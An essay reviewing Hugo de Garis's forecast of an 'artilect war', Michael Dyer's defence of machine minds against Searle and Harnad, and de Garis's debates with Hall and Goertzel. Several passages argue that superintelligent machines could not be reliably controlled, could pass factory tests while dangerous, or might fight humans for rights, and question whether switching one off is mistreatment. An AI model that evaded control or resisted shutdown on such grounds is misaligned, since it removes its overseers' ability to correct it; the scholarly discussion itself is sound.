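# Michael G. Dyer and Hugo de Garis on artilects and a war over building them

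## De Garis's forecast of artilects and a war over them

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist born in 1947, spent much of the 1990s and 2000s trying to build what he called artificial brains. He forecasts that machines of godlike intelligence will become possible this century, and that a war over whether to build them will kill billions of people. Michael G. Dyer, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of California, Los Angeles, who has written about whether machines can have minds, reportedly opposed him in a debate on that forecast.

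De Garis calls such a machine an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". His "Cosmists" want to build artilects, while his "Terrans" want nobody ever to build them because they might destroy humanity. He calls the war between the two camps the "artilect war". He uses "gigadeath" for deaths in the billions and "species dominance" for the underlying question of whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species.

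### From an article to a book

In the AI Magazine article *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) predicted that within a human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones. He thought researchers would need another generation to learn how to use them in brainlike ways. He expected the issue of species dominance to take over 21st-century politics and called for a world conference on it.

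The two camps appear in an essay he wrote that same spring for a philosophy journal, de Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, though the Terrans are still "Terras" there. He already foresaw a bitter conflict on a military scale. But a war with billions dead comes up only as a comparison, with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s who gave little thought to where their work might lead. He also saw a possible way out, which was to ship the Cosmists off to a distant planet and let them take their chances. (He worried that the artilects might come back.)

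By 2001, de Garis had given up on finding a way to avoid the war. In *The Artilect War*, a book-length draft, de Garis (2001) called a major war "almost certain" in the second half of the century and wrote of lying awake looking for a realistic way to avoid it and finding none. The book came out in 2005. De Garis (2008) condensed it, under the same title, for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Memphis that March.

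De Garis's confidence in this forecast varies considerably. In a September 1999 mailing-list post headed *Artilects & stuff*, a contributor quoted him as calling the war "almost inevitable" before 2100. In the abstract of his 2008 paper, he writes that the war will kill billions, but a few pages later he writes that the issue "may lead to" such a war. De Garis and Halioris (2009) made only the weaker claim, which almost anyone could accept, that the debate could cause conflict on a global scale.

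### The five premises

The argument itself stays much the same from the draft onward. It has five premises:

1. Machines can have minds.
2. Those minds can far surpass ours.
3. Nobody can reliably control them.
4. Humanity will split irreconcilably over building them.
5. The split will end in a war that kills billions.

De Garis supports the first premise with the example of pregnancy. A fertilized egg assembles molecules into an intelligent, conscious creature, and he argues that science can sooner or later copy the method. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that a conscious machine would need more than computation. De Garis says he is open to that but that it changes little, because a close enough copy of the biology would include whatever else consciousness requires.

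This is a cautious way to defend the premise, since it does not require computationalism, the view that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computations, whatever the material. But his second premise depends heavily on computationalism. His case for godlike machines is based on counting bit flips, and that count is evidence about minds only if computing is what minds do.

### The hardware estimate

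A bit flip is a switch from 0 to 1 or back. De Garis says the brain has 10^11 neurons, each with about 10^4 connections, and that each connection carries at most 10 bits a second. Multiplying these figures gives a maximum of about 10^16 flips a second for the whole brain.

For the artilect, de Garis's 2001 draft takes an asteroid of 10^40 atoms, stores one bit on each atom, and lets each atom flip in a femtosecond, which is 10^-15 seconds. That gives 10^55 flips a second, or 10^39 times the brain's rate. (He rounds the ratio up to 10^40 in the draft, and in 2008 he uses 10^52 flips and a ratio of 10^36. Nothing hangs on the difference.)

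De Garis expected memory chips to store one bit per atom by about 2020. He based this on extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. No such chips were on the market by the end of that year.

Heat is a bigger problem. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in the 1960s that erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, which at room temperature is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Ordinary circuits erase bits constantly because gates such as AND take in two bits and put out one. An artilect that erased a bit with every flip would give off around 3 × 10^34 watts, about 75 million times the output of the Sun. De Garis knows that his circuits would explode if they worked this way, so he relies on reversible computing. Each gate has as many outputs as inputs, so that the machine can compute an answer, copy it, and run backward to its starting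 state without erasing anything. The theory is sound, but nobody has built a reversible computer on anything near this scale.

Some of de Garis's further claims are wrong. He writes that an asteroid artilect could do four years of human study in picoseconds by spreading the work over its whole body. But the body is kilometers across, and light travels only about a third of a millimeter in a picosecond, so no signal could cross it in that time. He also says that a quantum computer with N quantum bits can often do 2^N operations at once, which for N = 10^40 would dwarf all the earlier numbers. But measuring the machine returns only one result, and the known exponential speedups are for problems with special structure, such as factoring.

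Even if the hardware works, it would not necessarily be intelligent. An asteroid whose atoms flip at random could reach the full 10^55 flips a second without thinking. De Garis grants this. In 2008 he noted that the best supercomputers were already close to 10^16 operations a second and were nowhere near intelligent by human standards. They lacked the right organization, which he expected to get from neuroscience. Molecule-sized robots would explore the living brain, engineers would copy what the robots found, and eventually an "intelligence theory" would explain why some brains are smarter than others.

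His own work illustrates the gap. The CAM-Brain Machine, a computer built to evolve small neural circuits, could handle 75 million artificial neurons. But in the 2001 draft he admits that he still had no artificial brain to show anyone, and that the circuits sometimes did not evolve at all.

The figure of 10^39 is a ratio between two pieces of hardware. De Garis reasons that if intelligence scales with speed and memory, the artilect would be smarter by the same factor. But the second premise doesn't need a gap that large. By his figures, electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. A machine that thought no better than a clever person, but a million times faster, would be enough to start the argument he predicts.

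### Why he rejects Asimov's rules

De Garis thinks it is naive to expect anything like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws to constrain an artilect. In Asimov's science fiction, these laws forbid robots to harm people and require robots to obey them.

In his 1990 essay, de Garis argues that an artilect improves itself by experiment, changing part of its own structure at random and keeping what works. Any machine has some top-level structures that evaluate everything else and that nothing else evaluates. Once the experiments reach those structures, the artilect has no standard left for calling a change good or bad, except perhaps whether it survives. Its "moral circuits" can then drift, and people are not intelligent enough by comparison to foresee where a given change will lead.

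Part of this is true by definition, because de Garis accepts that people will build machines that show real intelligence and stay totally obedient, but doesn't call them artilects. The remaining question is whether anyone would build the self-modifying kind. De Garis thinks they would, because armies will not dare to stop while the other side might carry on.

The step about top-level structures seems weaker, because a machine can judge a proposed change by its current values before making it. A machine that cared about people would have an excellent reason not to change the part of itself that makes it care.

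De Garis makes a better argument in his 2001 draft, one that doesn't require the artilect to tamper with itself. A brain has about a quadrillion connections, far too many for anyone to design, so engineers will have to evolve artificial brains by repeatedly mutating circuits, testing them and selecting the best. They score each circuit on what it does and never need to know how it works. De Garis evolved circuits for a living and reports that he usually didn't try to understand them. A builder who doesn't understand an artilect's circuits can't tell from its structure how it will treat people. Testing it in the factory doesn't solve the problem if it is smart enough to be dangerous during the test.

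### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgists

The fourth premise is about people. In de Garis's account, the Cosmists argue mostly from scale. Humans live eighty years on one small planet in a universe with a trillion trillion stars. An artilect could live forever, travel, and understand things that no human brain could. To a Cosmist, one artilect is worth a trillion trillion people, and refusing to build it would be a cosmic tragedy. Cosmists don't want humanity destroyed, but they accept that risk. De Garis also thinks momentum favors the Cosmists, because he expects artificial brains to become the world's largest industry and the United States and China to race to build smarter robot soldiers.

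Terrans answer that nobody can calculate the risk of extinction, and that the only way to eliminate it is never to build an artilect. They also object to letting the Cosmists build artilects in deep space, because the artilects could return. They believe that killing a few million Cosmists would be justified, if necessary, to save billions of lives.

The Cyborgists, whom de Garis calls Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding machinery to their brains. Some of them hope this will end the quarrel. De Garis says it would work only if everyone converted at the same rate, which they won't. By his figures, a few cubic centimeters of artilect material would do 10^39 flips a second, compared with the brain's 10^16, so the human share of the thinking would be next to nothing. He imagines a mother who has this done to her newborn and has, in effect, killed her baby. Terrans would see the result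 as an "artilect in human disguise" and hate it even more because it would be hard to spot.

De Garis describes himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. He asks readers to imagine an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger, which rules out plants, people and Beethoven. He thinks that would have been a tragedy, though the bacteria would have been better off. Yet in the essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* he dreads going down in history as the "father of gigadeaths", and says that humanity should have the chance to stop the artilect if it wants to. He did not want to halt the research at that point, because he thought dangerous machines were decades away and useful ones were closer. In the profile *Hugo de Garis*, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later debated him, called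 him "a seething, bubbling mass of contradictions".

De Garis finds the same division in his audiences. At the end of a talk, he asks for a vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe us out. He had expected about 10% to be Cosmists, but he reports splits of 50/50, sometimes 60/40 or 40/60. The vote stayed near the middle even when he made the talks more frightening. He concludes that such an even split will make the conflict bitter.

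A show of hands is weak evidence for this, because the people in the room had chosen to attend a lecture on godlike machines and their votes had no consequences. De Garis himself wondered whether they were voting at random. He later explained that most people feel strongly both ways and only a minority clearly belong to one camp. That is probably right, but it weakens the fourth premise, since it isn't obvious that people who are torn would start exterminating each other.

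An even split also doesn't fit his own account of how the war begins. In the 2001 draft, he expects most people to side with the Terrans when it matters, and thinks every country will probably adopt Terran policies in time.

### A war between humans

In that story, household robots grow smarter each year until something goes wrong. Perhaps a robot poisons its owners, or a network of military machines gets out of control. Governments then ban further progress. Committed Cosmists go underground, and a few hundred of them, posing as a mining company, set up a secret asteroid colony with advanced weapons for protection, but the Terrans find out. De Garis offers this only as speculation. By 2008 he had a different version, in which the Terrans seize a world government and begin a purge, and the Cosmists, who had anticipated this, fight back.

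In both versions humans are killing humans. The Terrans fear a different war, between humans and machines, which de Garis thinks would be so one-sided that he compares it to a person swatting a mosquito. The phrase "species war" blurs the two, and de Garis adds to the confusion a little by using "gigadeath" for both. The artilect war requires only that enough people believe artilects are possible and deadly, so it could happen even if the artilects would have been perfectly kind. Artilects could also wipe out humanity without an artilect war. De Garis acknowledges that if machines shot past human level in seconds, "the whole artilect debate will become irrelevant". His fifth premise therefore depends on progress being slow enough for two armies to form. He thinks it will be, because the brain is so complicated that people will decipher it only one piece at a time.

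### From millions of dead to billions

The death toll comes from a graph in de Garis's 2008 paper. He plots the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million dead, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million, then extends the curve to a late 21st-century war with billions dead. He also says that about 300 million people died for political reasons over the whole 20th century, but he does not use that figure in the extrapolation.

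Between 1815 and 1945, the death toll of a major war rose by a factor of 50 to 100, equivalent to doubling every 20 to 23 years. At that rate, a major war in 2090 would kill between 4 and 17 billion people, and the upper figure exceeds the population demographers expect by then. A straight line through the same two dates gives only 100 to 200 million deaths in 2090. Three data points are too few to determine which projection is right.

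The points on the graph are also hand-picked, and they leave out the Taiping Rebellion, the Chinese civil war of 1850 to 1864. Historians commonly put its dead at 20 million or more. If the graph included it, most of the rise between Napoleon and 1918 would already have happened by 1864.

De Garis is right that a war fought with late 21st-century weapons could kill billions. But so could a war fought with the nuclear arsenals of the 1980s, as he wrote in 1990, and nobody fought it. The possibility of gigadeath doesn't show how likely the war is, and no graph of past wars can settle that question.

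### The Extropians' objections

In June 2000, when a Discovery Channel documentary about his forecast was due to air, de Garis got little sympathy on the Extropians mailing list, even though it was a forum for people who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. Yudkowsky (2000), who later became famous for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, thought de Garis had chosen his projections for dramatic impact and saw no sign that he cared about preventing the holocaust he foresaw.

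*Re: Hugo de Garis* (Atkins, 2000) quotes the more serious objection, from Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at Oxford. Sandberg thought de Garis was exaggerating, and possibly worsening the problem he wanted to avoid, by setting up the conflict beforehand "in a very cartoonish manner". But he credited de Garis with thinking ahead about what AI would do to philosophy and ideology. Moss (2000), replying in the same thread, thought even that was too generous. Moss found it disturbing to put a more capable intelligence in the same category as a nuclear weapon, and asked when another person's abilities ever become a legitimate threat. Atkins doubted that one could debate an outcome nobody can know, and preferred to ask how much of the risk people can manage, how it compares with the risk of not building AI, and who should build it first.

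Sandberg's point is strong, because the war de Garis describes depends on people taking his argument seriously. In the 2008 version, the Terrans plan a first strike because waiting would be too dangerous, and the Cosmists arm themselves because they have been reading what the Terrans write.

De Garis comes closest to replying in his 2001 draft, where he admits that he paints the two camps in black and white "for dramatic effect" and that most people are probably a mixture. He writes that a shiver goes up his spine at the thought that his chapter might one day serve a movement that starts the worst war in history, as he thinks the ideas of Rousseau and Marx led to wars. He goes ahead because he wants humanity to have the choice of stopping the Cosmists in time. That is a good reason to warn people about artilects, but a much weaker reason to tell them, decades in advance, that the other side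 will come to exterminate them.

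## Dyer's published views on whether machines can have minds

Dyer worked mainly on getting computers to understand language, but in the early 1990s he also published a defense of the view that machines can have minds. A native of Washington, D.C., he earned his doctorate in computer science at Yale in 1982 and joined UCLA the following year. He became director of its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1984 and professor emeritus in 2017.

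### BORIS, a program that reads stories

Dyer described a program called BORIS in his dissertation, *In-Depth Understanding* (1982), which MIT Press published as a book in 1983. BORIS read short stories about divorces, legal disputes and favors between friends, and answered questions about them.

BORIS reads a story one word at a time. At each word, it searches its memory and adds to a record of who did what, what the characters wanted, how they planned to get it and how they felt about the result. It uses stored knowledge to infer what the text leaves out, such as what a lawyer does.

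When a character's plan goes wrong, BORIS looks for a pattern that fits the failure. Dyer called these patterns Thematic Abstraction Units. Each one records the plan, its intended effect, why it failed, and how to avoid or recover from that kind of failure. There is often a proverb for the same pattern, such as "the pot calling the kettle black" for hypocrisy. BORIS stores the story under the pattern, so a story about a divorce can lead it to retrieve one about a business deal in which somebody made the same kind of mistake.

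BORIS reads questions with the same machinery. It often finds the answer before reaching the end of the question. A question can also alter its memory of the story, which Dyer called a "Loftus effect" after the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed that leading questions can change what witnesses remember.

Dyer used understanding a story "in depth" to mean extracting the facts, working out what caused what, seeing why the story was worth telling, and remembering it in a way that brings it to mind when it becomes relevant. He wanted BORIS to handle a few complicated stories well, and didn't claim that it could understand stories in general this way. He wrote that only people could yet appreciate the significance of complex narratives.

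At UCLA, Dyer and his students built many more systems, which he lists in *Past Research Projects*. THUNDER read ironic stories and made ethical judgments about the characters. DETE, a neural network, learned to connect words with moving images. It described a red ball drifting downward as "red ball moves slowly down", and it could also turn words into images. In another project, simulated creatures learned to build walls by watching their parents and inferring what the parents were trying to build. Dyer also worked on Genesys, in which Jefferson, Collins and colleagues evolved computer programs with a genetic algorithm, a method close to the one de Garis used on his circuits.

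### Searle's Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle had argued since 1980 that a program may act as if it understands but never knows what it is talking about. Philosophers call the missing property "intentionality". Dyer (1990) replied to Searle in *Intentionality and Computationalism* and defended computationalism as a reasonable working hypothesis.

Searle's simplest example is a machine that multiplies 7 by 9 and gets 63 without knowing what a number is. Dyer agrees that an ordinary calculator knows nothing, but he describes a program called COUNT, which he thought people could build with the technology of the time. It would store the kind of knowledge about numbers that BORIS had about divorces. It would record that 4 is even, that counting means pairing objects with numerals in order, and when it last counted to a hundred. It could tell you in English what it thought of the number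 63. COUNT couldn't inspect the code that runs it, but people can't inspect their own neurons either. Dyer says that if knowing that you know something requires more than having knowledge about your knowledge, Searle's side has to say what else it requires.

The Chinese Room is Searle's more famous argument. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a book of instructions. People pass in notes in Chinese, and he uses the instructions to pass out replies that read like those of a Chinese speaker, without understanding a word. Searle argues that a computer running a program does only what the man does, so it doesn't understand either.

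Dyer gives the standard answer, the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole system understands. The man is like a capacitor, which is part of a radio but isn't itself a radio. Dyer also imagines filling a football field with people who raise and lower their hands by fixed rules, each playing the part of a wire or switch in an adding circuit. Together they add two numbers, although none of them knows what the whole field is doing.

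Searle answered that if the man memorized the whole book and did all the work in his head, there would be no larger system for the understanding to be in, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Dyer replies that one brain could then support two minds. The man might believe in democracy, while the replies he writes in Chinese are those of a communist who knows China well. If asked about these conversations in English, the man would know nothing about them, but the communist could discuss them at length in Chinese. Dyer sees no reason to take the man's word that the communist doesn't exist.

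He supports this with a stranger case, in which scientists discover a tiny creature inside each of our heads that reads the inputs to every neuron, looks up the correct output in a big book and makes the neuron fire accordingly. The creature has no idea what any of it means. Dyer asks whether we would then conclude that we had never understood English, and surely we wouldn't.

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist then at Princeton, replied in the same journal with *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors* (1990). He thought Searle's argument worked. Normally, he explained, nobody can be sure whether something else has a mind, because the only way to find out is to be that thing. But according to computationalism, anything that runs the right program has the mental states that go with it, so Searle can run the program himself and report that he doesn't understand Chinese. Harnad called this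 "Searle's Periscope".

Harnad argues that positing a second mind merely restates the theory he considers refuted. Dyer lists three possible outcomes when the man memorizes the book: two minds taking turns, two minds in different parts of the brain, or one merged mind. Harnad points out that Dyer omitted a fourth, in which no new mind appears. He writes that memorizing meaningless symbols can cause only "intense boredom, perhaps a headache". He also rejects the comparison with neurons because it assumes that neurons produce thought by manipulating symbols.

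Searle's argument is supposed to show that the communist doesn't exist, and it fails, though Harnad is right that Dyer hasn't shown that he does exist. Computationalism implies that running the program produces a mind that understands Chinese, but not that the person running it can feel that mind from the inside, so the periscope may be pointing at the wrong mind. The story of the tiny creature makes the same point without assuming anything about how ordinary neurons work, because we already know that we understand English. An operator who doesn't understand a language can therefore run a system that does, though it is still open whether the Chinese program is such a system.

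Dyer weakens his case with an unnecessary claim that the man doesn't exist while the brain is doing the communist's computations. In Searle's story, the man may be fully conscious as he follows the rules. Dyer has a better example of his own, a program written in the programming language Lisp that answers English questions about Lisp. The software that executes the Lisp code can't understand an English question, but the program running on top of it can answer one, and both run at the same time.

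### Simulated storms and simulated thoughts

Searle also argues that a simulation of a thing is not the thing itself. A simulated tornado doesn't knock down houses, so he sees no reason why a simulated mind should think.

Dyer answers that a tornado is made of a particular material, moving air, while thinking may be a matter of how patterns are organized. A Gothic church built of clay or plastic bricks is still Gothic, provided the bricks can bear the weight. If thought is information processing, then a computer that simulates the processing is actually thinking. He adds that the patterns alone aren't enough. A videotape of a computer's activity shows the same patterns but can't produce new ones, because it lacks the causal structure that generated them.

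Harnad calls this circular because, as he puts it, Dyer is saying that if thinking is symbol crunching, then thinking is symbol crunching. A simulated plane doesn't fly and a simulated furnace doesn't heat, and Harnad sees no reason to make an exception for thought.

The charge of circularity is fair, and Dyer more or less admits it by calling the idea an assumption. But Harnad's examples of planes and furnaces also don't settle whether simulated thinking is real thinking. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator gets real sums right, and one that simulates a chess player can beat a person at chess. Simulating an activity is therefore sometimes the same as doing it, and Dyer and Harnad disagree about whether this is true of thinking.

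Dyer considers whether the mind might depend on physics far below the neuron, perhaps down to quarks. He replies that if nature consists of smallest indivisible units, a computer could in principle simulate it exactly, though it might take 10^16 fast processors a year to simulate a few instants in a tiny region. His reply relies on the claim that quantum physics rules out continuous quantities, which is too strong. The standard theory makes some quantities discrete, such as the energy levels of an atom, but treats space and time as continuous. A very good approximation might still be enough for a mind, though Harnad would still ask whether the simulated brain was thinking.

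### Harnad's demand for grounding

Harnad accepts Searle's conclusion about programs but thinks robots could escape it. He compares a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. You could look up words forever without finding out what any of them means. At some point, symbols have to connect to the things they stand for. Harnad calls this "symbol grounding" and thinks it requires transducers, devices such as eyes and motors that convert one form of energy into another. Searle can carry out a program's instructions in his head, but he can't convert light into electrical signals by following rules.

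Harnad therefore rejects the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in a typed conversation. He wants a "Total Turing Test", in which a robot must also see, handle and name real objects as well as a person does.

Dyer replies that words in a program can connect to internal representations instead of to other words. A program's representation of a chair could include its legs, the wood it is made of, and the fact that wood can give people splinters. If these representations relate to one another as the real things do, he thinks the program understands the word "chair" even if it has never seen a chair.

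Harnad says that this leaves the interpreting to the human observer. When a programmer labels one part of COUNT "knowledge" and another "episodic memory", those labels make it easy to see a mind there. He compares this to reading tea leaves and then defending the reading by reading more of them, and he calls it being lost in the "hermeneutic hall of mirrors", where "hermeneutic" means interpretive. The objection seems right about COUNT, and it applies just as well to BORIS, where Dyer named the pattern for hypocrisy. It is weaker against DETE, which had to match its words to images.

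Dyer also thinks the ordinary Turing test already checks for grounding, because the testers can ask anything. They might ask how an apple feels when you rub it against your cheek, or how much of your face you can touch if you put your right hand behind your neck and bring it around to the left side. To answer, he says, a machine would have to move a real body, simulate one or imagine moving one.

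Language models can now answer questions like these without having a body. On Dyer's view, they must have built up suitable representations from text. But many people have drawn the opposite lesson. *Computational Modeling and Consciousness 5* (2023), for example, argues that GPT-4's success shows that conversation was never a sufficient sign of intelligence. This is a problem for Dyer's test, because a fluent answer about an apple might come from imagining the apple or from having absorbed a lot of writing about apples, and you may not be able to tell which from the conversation alone.

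Dyer answered Harnad's commentary in the same 1990 volume, in *Finding Lost Minds*, and the two men continued the debate three years later. In *Computationalism, Neural Networks and Minds, Analog or Otherwise*, Dyer (1993) raised two objections. In the first, "Out of Sight, Out of Mind", a machine can read and understand Harnad's papers, but by Harnad's theory it would lose its mind if its eyes and other sensors were disconnected. In the second, the machine is connected to a virtual reality and has a whole sensory life without any physical transducers.

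Harnad accepts the first result if a computer with a few trivial sensors could pass the Total Turing Test. Removing the sensors would then "turn the mental lights off". He doubts that such a machine could pass, because he thinks the brain consists mostly of transducers and analog processes all the way through. He also objects to a virtual robot in a virtual world, though not to a real robot in one, because he thinks that when both are virtual, only symbols are left for somebody to interpret.

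Harnad's position is consistent, but hard to accept. It implies that unplugging the camera makes a mind disappear, even though nothing inside the computer has to change at that moment. Blindfolding a person is a different case if the brain really is transducers throughout, but Dyer had pointed out in 1990 that a computer's circuits are transducers too. Harnad grants this and replies only that a computer is the wrong kind of device, without explaining what makes a device the right kind. He writes that beyond his test "the only thing left is trust", and he admits that even a robot that passed it might have no mind.

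Dyer and Harnad did not persuade each other. In his later essay *What's Wrong and Right About Searle's Chinese Room Argument?* (2001), Harnad still held that Searle had found a fatal flaw in computationalism.

### Civil rights for machines

In these two papers, Dyer discusses machines that match people but not machines that far surpass them. He ends the 1990 paper with some remarks on how people should treat a machine that seems to have a mind.

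Dyer expects experience and politics, more than philosophy, to settle whether machines can have minds. Either machines that behave as if they have minds will convince people that they do, or "they will have to fight humans for their civil rights". He doesn't mean that politics determines whether machines have minds. Earlier in the paper, he jokes that if social convention could determine this, we could find out whether machines think by taking a vote.

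Dyer says that if a machine acts as if it knows what it is talking about, we should treat it as though it does until somebody produces a convincing argument that machines lack minds. He thinks this will keep us from mistreating alien forms of intelligence, whether built by people or evolved on other planets. He compares belief in a special human intentionality to vitalism, the old belief that living things contain a life force.

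This is sensible as a rule for avoiding cruelty, since it doesn't require anyone to solve the problem of consciousness first. The comparison with vitalism is weaker. Biologists abandoned vitalism because they had explained growth and heredity in terms of chemistry, but nobody has explained consciousness in a comparable way.

The rule also fits badly with what he says about animals. He writes that a dog or cat can move with great skill but lacks intentionality because it doesn't know that it knows. Yet he counts the perception of pain as part of having a mind, and a dog can certainly be in pain. Harnad had complained that Dyer looked for minds in knowledge about one's own knowledge, when the hard part was feeling anything at all. His complaint seems right when the question is whom we can mistreat, because an animal that can't describe itself can still suffer, while a machine might talk brilliantly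 about itself and feel nothing.

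## What Dyer and de Garis argued, and where

There is no known transcript, recording or report of a debate between Dyer and de Garis. It may never have taken place, and if it did, its date, venue and content are unknown. There is film of de Garis debating J. Storrs Hall on the same forecast, according to *Debate on AGI* (2009), a post by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

From Dyer's published views, we can infer how much of de Garis's argument he would have to accept. These inferences rest mostly on his 1990 paper, which discusses neither artilects nor a war over them. His computationalism supports the premise that machines can have minds. It also gives some support to the premise that those minds can far surpass ours, but leaves the other three premises open.

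### Machines with minds

Dyer would almost certainly have accepted that machines can have minds, though he called computationalism a working hypothesis. He would probably have gone further than de Garis, who relies on engineers copying biology closely enough.

Dyer considers the possibility that thinking, like digestion, depends on the chemistry of living cells. He imagines replacing each molecule in a neuron with a binary description of its shape and chemistry, then writing a program that applies all the laws by which molecules interact. The descriptions would change in step with the real molecules. If life consists in how the parts interact, he says, the simulation is really alive, so a mind that depended on life could still run on a computer. He admits that anyone who reserves "alive" for actual molecules will disagree.

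In *Harnad responds*, Harnad disagrees. He sees no reason to think that a virtual cell is alive in the way a real one is, and he takes the same view of simulated thought. De Garis doesn't have to settle this dispute, because even if Harnad is right, engineers might still build an artificial brain from real materials. This makes de Garis's version of the premise safer than Dyer's.

The Terrans' fears don't depend on who is right about consciousness, either. Searle's argument sets no limit on how intelligently a program can act, and a machine that could outwit an army would frighten people whether or not it understood anything. The question matters more to the Cosmists, because an artilect can hardly be worth a trillion trillion people if it has no mind. A Cosmist who agreed with Searle would be risking humanity to build a machine that understood nothing.

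### Minds far beyond ours

Dyer writes that the "nature, complexity and sheer volume" of the brain's patterns separate human minds from AI programs, and he sees no fundamental barrier in that difference. His claim is about machines matching people, and he doesn't say how far a machine could surpass them.

Dyer's view makes it harder to deny that a machine could surpass humans. If a mind doesn't depend on a particular material, the same mind could run on a faster one, and greater speed alone would be enough for de Garis's argument.

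But this depends on how much of the brain the machine has to reproduce. If the firing patterns of neurons are enough, electronics has an enormous advantage. If the mind depends on physics down to the level of quarks, Dyer's guess about the computing needed implies that a simulated person would be vastly slower than a real one. Computationalism could be true in either case, so we can't infer from it which kind of machine to expect. The neuron-level version seems much more likely, but the evidence for that has to come from neuroscience.

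### Control

De Garis thought people couldn't control a machine much smarter than they are, partly because he expected an artilect to experiment on its own structure until its moral circuits drifted. Dyer's paper bears on that reason but doesn't discuss whether people could control such a machine.

Dyer imagines a program, COUNT, that can't access the code that runs it, so on his view a machine can have a mind without being able to rewrite itself. De Garis could agree, because he calls only self-modifying machines artilects. But if Dyer is right, de Garis's worry about drifting circuits doesn't follow from machines having minds.

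COUNT is less useful against de Garis's better argument, that engineers will have to evolve artificial brains and won't understand the result, because programmers would write COUNT's knowledge in pieces they could read. But computationalism applies equally to circuits that nobody can read, since whether a program has a mind is a separate question from whether its builder understands it. Dyer notes that an ordinary computer can simulate any neural network, and he lists evolutionary techniques among his research interests.

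In his reply to Harnad about sensors, Dyer describes a robot whose brain, body and surroundings are all simulated. It "stands" in a room looking at a chair, and when it moves, the program computes the signals its eyes and muscles would now produce and sends them to its brain. If Dyer is right that such a robot can have a mind, researchers could study a machine mind without giving it a body in the real world. This suggests a safeguard, though Dyer doesn't propose it as one.

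This would only partly help, because the machine could still influence anyone it talked to. It also couldn't clean a house or fight a war, and de Garis expects people to build smarter machines largely because they want robots for jobs like these.

Dyer says we should give a machine that seems to have a mind the benefit of the doubt, which makes controlling artilects harder to justify. If he is right, rewiring an artilect to keep it obedient or switching it off for good might be mistreatment. A Terran ban on building artilects would avoid this problem.

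### Two camps and a war

Nothing in the paper puts Dyer in either camp. His concern for alien minds doesn't make him a Cosmist, because wanting to treat machine minds decently once they exist is very different from wanting to build godlike ones at the risk of human extinction.

Dyer's question also divides people differently from de Garis's. A Terran could agree with all of Dyer's paper and be more alarmed because of it. A company could believe its robots had no minds and still build smarter ones every year because they sold well. Even if everyone accepted computationalism, people could still disagree about whether to build artilects.

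Dyer expects some resistance to machine minds. He compares belief in a special human intentionality to the reactions against Copernicus, who removed humanity from the center of the universe, and Darwin, who removed its special position among the animals. Those quarrels were bitter, but they didn't lead to a world war. They are poor evidence that people would get used to artilects, though, because Darwin threatened people's pride, whereas the Terrans think an artilect might kill them.

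Dyer comes closest to predicting a war when he remarks that machines may have to fight humans for their civil rights. Even read literally, this differs from de Garis's artilect war, which has humans on both sides.

Dyer probably didn't mean a literal war, since he had just called the acceptance of machine minds an "empirical and political issue", and he doesn't predict that anyone will die. A struggle for civil rights makes sense for beings who need something that others can refuse them. A machine with mental capacities "trillions of trillions of times above the human level", as de Garis puts it, wouldn't need to ask people for rights, so Dyer was more likely imagining machines about as capable as people.

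## De Garis's debates with J. Storrs Hall and Ben Goertzel

De Garis has debated his forecast in public with two AI researchers who, like Dyer, see no barrier to machine minds. J. Storrs Hall argued in 2009 that advanced AI would bring a utopia. Ben Goertzel debated de Garis in 2025 and 2026. He expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to benefit humanity.

### Hall's utopia

Hall debated de Garis on March 9, 2009, in Arlington, Virginia, at a workshop held the day after that year's conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI-09). Hall chaired the workshop and was then president of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology and other advanced technologies. AGI-09's *The Future of AI* (2009) billed the debate as "Artilect War or Utopia?" Hall called his talk "AGI: The Pathway to a Much, Much Better World". De Garis predicted the most passionate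 war humanity has ever known, according to IEET's summary of his position, and rebuttals followed.

Hall had already explained his limited optimism in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. He called an AI without a conscience "a superhuman psychopath" and thought somebody would almost certainly build one, probably within two decades. Armies and companies sponsored much of the most advanced research. Armies don't want machines that question orders on moral grounds, and companies mainly want profits. Hall therefore expected a wide variety of AIs with different goals, and he asked how they could become a stable community of moral agents.

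He thinks there will be time to influence this, because he doubts that an AI could leap far past human level overnight. He estimated that only the top ten or so supercomputers in 2007 could have run a mind in the human range, and nobody had the software. Even a machine as good as a human AI researcher would add only one more researcher to the field. He expected about a decade to pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and ones significantly more capable than people.

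Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but AI systems came to write much of their makers' software while people still drove most of the trucks. His arithmetic about researchers is also doubtful. He points out elsewhere in the chapter that AIs can reproduce by copying the program, so the first good AI researcher could become a thousand once somebody had the hardware to run the copies.

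A slow takeoff doesn't help Hall much against de Garis, because de Garis needs progress to be slow enough for two armies to form. A decade in which, as Hall puts it, no person, group or school of thought is in control seems like a good time for that to happen. A few superhuman psychopaths would also push people to join the side against AI, since in de Garis's own story the public turns against AI after machines start doing harm.

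### Whether smarter machines would be kinder

Hall's more important claim is that intelligence tends to make its owner behave better. Human babies, he says, are born ready to lie, cheat and steal because evolution prepared them for the nastiest surroundings they might meet. Engineers could instead make AIs that start out nice and learn selfishness only if they need it. An AI could inherit the experience of many earlier AIs and read everything people have written about ethics. It could also live forever, so it would have a reason to care about the distant future, and others would have longer to discover anything it did wrong.

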